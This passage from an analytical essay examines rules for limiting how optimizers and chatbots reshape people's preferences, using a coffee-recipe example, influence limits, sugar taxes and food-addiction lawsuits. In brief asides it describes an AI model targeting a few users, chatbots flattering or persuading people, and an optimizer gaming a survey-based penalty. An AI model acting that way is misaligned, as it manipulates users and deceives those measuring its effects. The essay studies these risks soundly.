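$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_t \Delta(t) \le K, \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \text{ for all } t$$

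Here $\theta_t$ is the person's preference state at time $t$, $\pi$ is the system's way of acting, $\pi_0$ is the baseline, $d$ measures distance, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible outcomes. $K$ limits total influence, and $\delta_{\max}$ limits how far preferences can differ from the baseline at any one time.

For the coffee company, let $\theta_t$ be the number of cans of B that a person would buy in week $t$ if offered it. The baseline is the value for people who drink A, which stays at 8. For people who drink B, $\theta_t$ rises to 8.8, then 9.5, and reaches 11.6 in the eighth week, 3.6 cans above the baseline. The differences from the baseline over the eight weeks add up to 16.8. If the limit is 10 cans for the total and 3 for any single week, B exceeds both. A recipe with half of B's effect on habit would pass, with a total of 7.7 and a highest weekly difference of 1.6.

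Kanwal and Tran describe $\delta_{\max}$ as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline. A product that raised demand by 3 cans overnight would pass. The use of averages is a more serious weakness if a company calculates them across all users, because a system can target a few people, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues did. If a system moved 2% of people by 50 points and left the rest alone, the average would move by one point. If it pushed half its users one way and half the other, the average might not move at all. A limit for each person, or for the most affected 1%, would catch both cases but would need much better data.

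A softer version subtracts a penalty for each can of difference instead of setting a limit. These are the scores over 26 weeks, with a penalty of 0.6 points per can:

| What the company scores | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sales | 260 | 311.6 | 232.7 | B |
| Sales with the habit stock held at zero | 260 | 208 | 312 | C |
| Sales minus the penalty | 260 | 249.4 | 185.0 | A |

The penalty applies to any distance from the baseline, in either direction, so it counts against C as well as B, and it would count against a dish that teaches a child to like vegetables. Its size also affects the result. At 0.3 points per can, B would lose an eight-week test but still win a 26-week test.

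### Why the baseline is a value judgement

These calculations used drinking A as the baseline. The company could instead have compared B with drinking no canned coffee, or with drinking whatever its competitors sell. If the baseline is what people drink today, B's regular drinkers are already at the baseline, and moving them to A would count as influence. By the same reasoning, a program that helped smokers quit could use up its influence budget and have to stop.

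Kanwal and Tran accept that choosing a baseline is partly a moral decision. They think minimal intervention is a suitable comparison in some settings, but that in education a human tutor may be a better one, because a tutor is supposed to change the student. They also say a baseline of no intervention works badly where people's existing preferences involve harm, as in addiction. Because the baseline depends on such judgments, the rule does little to settle disputed cases. Someone who thinks a chatbot should encourage exercise will choose a baseline in which people exercise more, and the chatbot's encouragement will then hardly count as influence.

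The other difficulty is that nobody can observe $\theta_t$. A company has to estimate it from behaviour, ratings and what people say, and these have all the same problems as purchase records, such as the difficulty of telling discovery from habit. When preferences can't be observed directly, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing what people choose in a fixed situation. Google did something similar when it showed both groups of users the same ads.

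Even the wording of a survey can affect what people say they want. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people were more favourable to a medical treatment when they heard how many patients survived than when they heard how many died, though the numbers were equivalent. An optimizer whose penalty depended on a survey would gain from wording that made people seem unchanged. Kanwal and Tran offer their rule as a starting point for research and report no experiment, so nobody knows yet how badly these errors would affect it.

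### Asking a different judge

A company could keep its scoring method but use the opinions of people who have never tried B, who have no habit to bias them. But they judge by first impressions, so they favour novelty, and the company can satisfy them with a very good first sip. They may also be an unusual group, because after a few years most people who have never tried a popular coffee probably don't care for coffee.

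Asking newcomers for their opinions doesn't protect a chatbot's users from flattery either, since people seem to like flattery from the start. Collecting fresh opinions from the same people later doesn't necessarily help. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone a system has already changed may ask it to keep her as she is.

Kanwal and Tran propose that a system is acceptable only if the person, looking back, wouldn't much prefer another course that had been readily available. People who have used the product for a long time know more about it, but like other tests of reflective endorsement, this one relies on the judgment of someone the product has already changed. People also often value an option more just because they chose it, especially if they had no strong preference before. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine this test with their limit on influence, so that a system can't pass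 just by changing the person who judges it.

Companies can also bias the result by choosing whom to ask. Suppose 1,000 people start drinking B and 300 later stop. If 80% of the remaining 700 are glad they started, but only 20% of the 300 who stopped are, then a survey of current customers gives 80%, while a survey of everyone who started gives 62%.

The last possible standard is the buyer's opinion of her own wants. The company could ask whether she would like to want its coffee more, less or about as much as she does now. Asked the same about cigarettes, many smokers would say less. But buyers give up nothing by choosing one answer over another, and some will say whatever sounds responsible. A chatbot could also persuade people to change their answers.

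Wishes carry more weight if people have to act on them. Suppose buyers could set a weekly limit in advance, and the company ignored any sales above it when scoring its recipes. If B's regulars had set a limit of 10 cans, the 13 they now buy would count as 10, and B would have no advantage over A. The company could get around this by suggesting a high limit, or by asking only after the habit had formed. Researchers have asked smokers and vapers about their wishes, but choosing products by the answers would go much further.

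### Taxes and limits on ingredients

A company that profits from changing its buyers has little reason to adopt these safeguards voluntarily. Governments can impose rules, some of which have a long record with real buyers.

The United Kingdom announced a levy on sugary soft drinks in 2016 and began collecting it in 2018. Manufacturers paid 18 pence a litre on drinks with at least 5 g of sugar per 100 ml and 24 pence on those with at least 8 g, so they could pay less by cutting sugar. Peter Scarborough and colleagues found that by February 2019 only about 15% of the drinks they tracked were still above the lower threshold, about 34 percentage points lower than expected from earlier trends. David Pell and colleagues found that a year after the levy began, households were buying about as much soft drink as expected but getting roughly 10% less sugar from it.

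The sugar-water ratings from the taste test on 100 people suggest why manufacturers might be willing to change their recipes. According to the curve fitted to those ratings, cutting sugar from the bliss point to just under 50 g per litre, where the levy started, would lower average liking by only about one point, though people who prefer sweeter drinks would mind more. A tax with thresholds also encourages manufacturers to stop cutting sugar once they are just below a threshold, and to replace sugar with something the tax doesn't cover.

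The levy applies to sugar whether or not sugar changes what anyone wants. Eating sweeter food for six months had no measurable effect on people's liking for sweetness, so the main reason to tax sugar is health. If B's habit came from caffeine, the tax wouldn't affect it. A tax on the habit itself would work like the penalty in the table, but a government would first have to measure the habit.

Limits on ingredients have the same weakness, because a regulator has to know which ingredient matters. Several recent American rules restrict colours, which probably affect how attractive a food looks more than whether people form a habit. West Virginia listed some colour additives as "poisonous and injurious" although the FDA had approved them. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Food Litigation Watch*, a court found that this created uncertainty and allowed arbitrary enforcement, and the state appealed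 in January 2026. The FDA has revoked its authorization of one dye, Red No. 3, in food.

Salt is a better candidate, because people's taste for it can adjust to their diet. A limit on every company would let people's tastes change together, without any one company losing customers to saltier rivals. The regulator would then be changing people's preferences, and whether people considered this a benefit would depend on which baseline they thought was right. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent would be a ban on particular behaviour, such as claiming to have feelings, though developers might find other ways to produce the same attachment.

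These rules also hurt people who like the products as they are, and the harm can fall mostly on the poor. In June 2026 a judge ruled that the federal government can't stop people from spending food aid on candy and sugary drinks, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Judge rules government can't stop SNAP dollars from buying candy* (2026) reports. The ruling ended restrictions that 23 states had introduced or planned, which would have applied only to people on food aid.

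### Lawsuits against food companies

Courts can make companies pay for harm after it happens, which could make habit-forming products less profitable. In December 2024, Brian Martinez filed a lawsuit in Philadelphia against eleven manufacturers, including Kraft Heinz and PepsiCo, saying their products had given him type 2 diabetes and fatty liver disease. According to Inside Class Actions' *Federal Court Dismisses Ultra-Processed Food Addiction Lawsuit* (2026), he also alleged that the companies had used methods like the tobacco industry's to make their foods addictive.

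The court dismissed the case in August 2025, and on 30 June 2026 it refused to let Martinez file a new version. Agneshwar and Wiesner (2026) describe the ruling in *UPF Litigation Update*. The new complaint was 437 pages long and listed 179 products that Martinez said he had consumed between 2009 and 2021. Judge Perez concluded that he would still have become ill if one or more of the products or companies had been absent, so the complaint didn't adequately claim that any of them had caused his illness. Its evidence showed only that certain ingredients were correlated with disease.

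This test is demanding. Even if 179 foods together did make someone ill, each contributing a little, taking away any one of them would leave him just as ill, so no single food would count as the cause. *Market-share liability* partly addresses this problem by dividing the damages among companies according to how much each sold. But the court held that it applies only to products that are practically identical, and Martinez had listed foods with dozens of different ingredients.

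The court said that the complaint might plausibly allege that ultra-processed foods, or some of their ingredients, can raise the risk of certain diseases. It did not find that the foods are harmless. Agneshwar and Wiesner, who defend companies against product liability claims, call the problem of proving what caused one person's illness "likely insurmountable" in cases like this. One would expect that view from them, but the evidence linking one man's diabetes to one brand of crackers is weak.

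The ruling doesn't allow Martinez to amend his complaint again, according to *Food giants defeat lawsuit calling ultraprocessed products addictive* (Zimmerman, 2026). He has appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania. Similar cases continue elsewhere. A week after the Philadelphia ruling, a plaintiff in Florida narrowed his complaint to one disease and about 80 products, but it still makes the same claims against every company.

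San Francisco took a different approach on 2 December 2025, when it sued ten manufacturers, including Kraft Heinz, Coca-Cola and Nestlé. The city alleges in *San Francisco City Attorney Chiu sues largest manufacturers of ultra-processed foods* that they knew their products were making people ill but kept developing "increasingly addictive and harmful products" to increase their profits. The suit relies on California's laws on unfair competition and *public nuisance* (harm to the health of a whole community), so the city doesn't have to prove which food made which person ill.

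The city wants the companies to pay for health education and supplies of "real food", and to limit their marketing to children and vulnerable adults, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Food Wars and the Courts Part II* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Ultra-Processed Food Manufacturers Face New Litigation Challenges in California and Beyond* adds that the city may also seek changes in how the companies make their products. Of these remedies, only changes to production would directly affect a closed loop, by removing some recipes from those the optimizer can choose.

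So far the two sides have argued mostly about where to hold the case. The companies wanted a federal court, but on 23 April 2026 a judge sent the case back to a California state court. In August the city failed to recover the $83,000 it had requested for the costs of that dispute (O'Brien, 2026, *Judge denies San Francisco's $83K request in UPF suit*). The city's main claims still have to survive the companies' attempts to dismiss them.

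Just Food's *Industry defends corner as San Francisco lodges UPF lawsuit* quotes the industry's reply that companies follow the FDA's safety standards and sell "safe, affordable and convenient products that consumers depend on every day." A trade group told DW that ultra-processed food has no agreed definition. These points are reasonable, since a company needs to know in advance which recipes could get it sued, and cheap food that keeps well is valuable to people with little money or time. But safety standards mostly concern whether a food is safe to eat, and a product could meet all of them while changing what people want. Customers' dependence on a product also doesn't prove that it is good for them, for the same reason that repeat purchases don't.

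Liability could even discourage companies from finding out what their products do. The best evidence against recipe B would be the company's own randomized experiment on its buyers, and a company that fears lawsuits may prefer not to run one. AI developers have the same reason to avoid such experiments. A law could remove this incentive by requiring large companies to test for preference change and publish the results.
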